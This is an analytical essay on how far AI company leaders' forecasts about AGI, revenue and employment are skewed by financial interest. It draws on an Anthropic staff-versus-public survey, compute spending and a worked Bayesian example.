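After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, which slowed work on them. It later restricted one model, Astra, but this had little effect on its total use of computing power. OpenAI reports that the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, while use by other models rose by 17.2% and replaced about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons to tighten security after an attack. Its actions are therefore modest evidence that its leaders fear losing control.

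Company leaders give up even less when they call for others to stop. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month, and a pause would have given the company time to catch up.

Spending on computing power is stronger evidence. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. No company would promise so much if its leaders privately expected demand to stall, although investors would bear most of the loss. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said Anthropic bought less than his most optimistic forecast would justify because the company could go bankrupt if growth came even a year later than expected. His purchases therefore allow for a wide range of dates, which his best-known predictions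 do not convey.

#### Which way the errors lean

If financial interest distorts their forecasts, leaders should err towards early dates more than outsiders do on the same questions. Musk's errors fit this pattern, since his predictions were far too early both for AI in general and for driverless cars, which Tesla was selling as a future feature. But outside experts also predicted driverless taxis too early, so people without Tesla shares made part of the same error.

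Insiders did better on other questions. In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion for the year. OpenAI had a strong incentive to give investors a high number, but its forecast was close to the roughly $13 billion it took in. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, who had no access to the accounts, predicted only about half the annualised revenue that the three leading companies eventually reached.

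The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could settle whether AI company leaders' forecasts are more skewed than other people's, since it includes 20 people from leading AI companies who answer the same questions as everyone else. A handful of cases chosen after the fact cannot settle this.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic has published the largest comparison of insiders and the public. In August 2026 it asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions, and 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered (Zhou 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues 2026) reports the results. Anthropic ran the study itself, although the researchers included the academic economists Charles Jones and Anton Korinek.

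| Question | Anthropic staff | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over 50% | 5% (workers) |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that staff on average expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 75% of their working hours by 2030, compared with 28% among employed adults. When the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

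The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves.

Financial interest is one possible explanation. Many employees own shares, and Anthropic published the survey ten days before newspapers described the risks in its share offering. Selection is another possible explanation, because people who expect little from AI rarely apply to work there. The published results also cover only the staff who responded, and those who find the subject exciting may be more likely to respond.

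Leaders' experience of their own workplaces probably shapes their forecasts too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Code written per person, sales closed and contracts processed had all risen. The same employees produced more after they adopted new tools, which makes it less likely that the gains came simply from hiring better people. Someone who works in such a place may honestly expect other workplaces to follow. But AI is unusually good at software, and a hospital or school would be harder to reorganise. Even at Anthropic, non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

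Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same people for forecasts before they join and after they leave, or by comparing employees who own many shares with contractors who own none. Anthropic could also survey heavy users of AI at companies that don't sell AI. If those users expected nearly as much from AI as Anthropic's staff do, experience using AI would explain most of the gap.

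Events have already favoured the staff's forecast on the Nobel question. Three months after the survey, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The result does not strictly meet the description, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and Alpöge is an Anthropic mathematician, but it makes the public's 39% look low. Some employees may have known in August that such work was going well, and insiders are worth asking because they can have this kind of knowledge.

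### How much a leader's forecast should count

Listeners learn little from a forecast that the speaker would have made whatever he or she believed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If AGI will arrive by then, 70% of company leaders privately expect it, and if it won't, 40% still do. An honest leader reports his or her actual belief. A leader who wants to please investors predicts AGI 90% of the time when he or she expects it and 60% of the time when he or she doesn't. The table shows how likely the listener should think AGI by 2030 is after hearing from each kind of leader.

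| | Leader predicts AGI by 2030 | Leader predicts no AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest leader | 30% | 11% |
| Interested leader | 22% | 15% |

A bold forecast from a leader who gains by making it raises the chance of AGI by only two points, while an admission from the same leader that AGI is further away lowers it by five. The leader's motive weakens the bold forecast as evidence more than it weakens the admission, but it never turns the forecast into evidence against AGI. It would therefore be a mistake to think AGI less likely because Altman predicted it.

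How much to discount a leader's prediction should depend on its subject. Leaders know a great deal about what their unreleased models can do and about their own sales, and they predict these best. They know much less than hospital managers or labour economists about how quickly other organisations will change. They have the same financial interest in both kinds of prediction, so a claim about next year's model deserves more weight than one about employment in 2030.

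Forecasts also deserve more weight when the forecaster specifies exactly what would count as failure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has predicted that AI will help to make a Nobel Prize-winning discovery within a year, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. The prize often comes decades after the discovery, so nobody will be able to check this prediction when the year is up. Clark also expects companies run solely by AI to earn millions of dollars within 18 months, which anyone with access to their accounts could check. Altman's next deadline is March 2028, by which time OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher. Fortune describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions, which is far more demanding than the definition of the intern. The test would be better if OpenAI published the full criteria beforehand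 and let somebody else decide whether it had met them.
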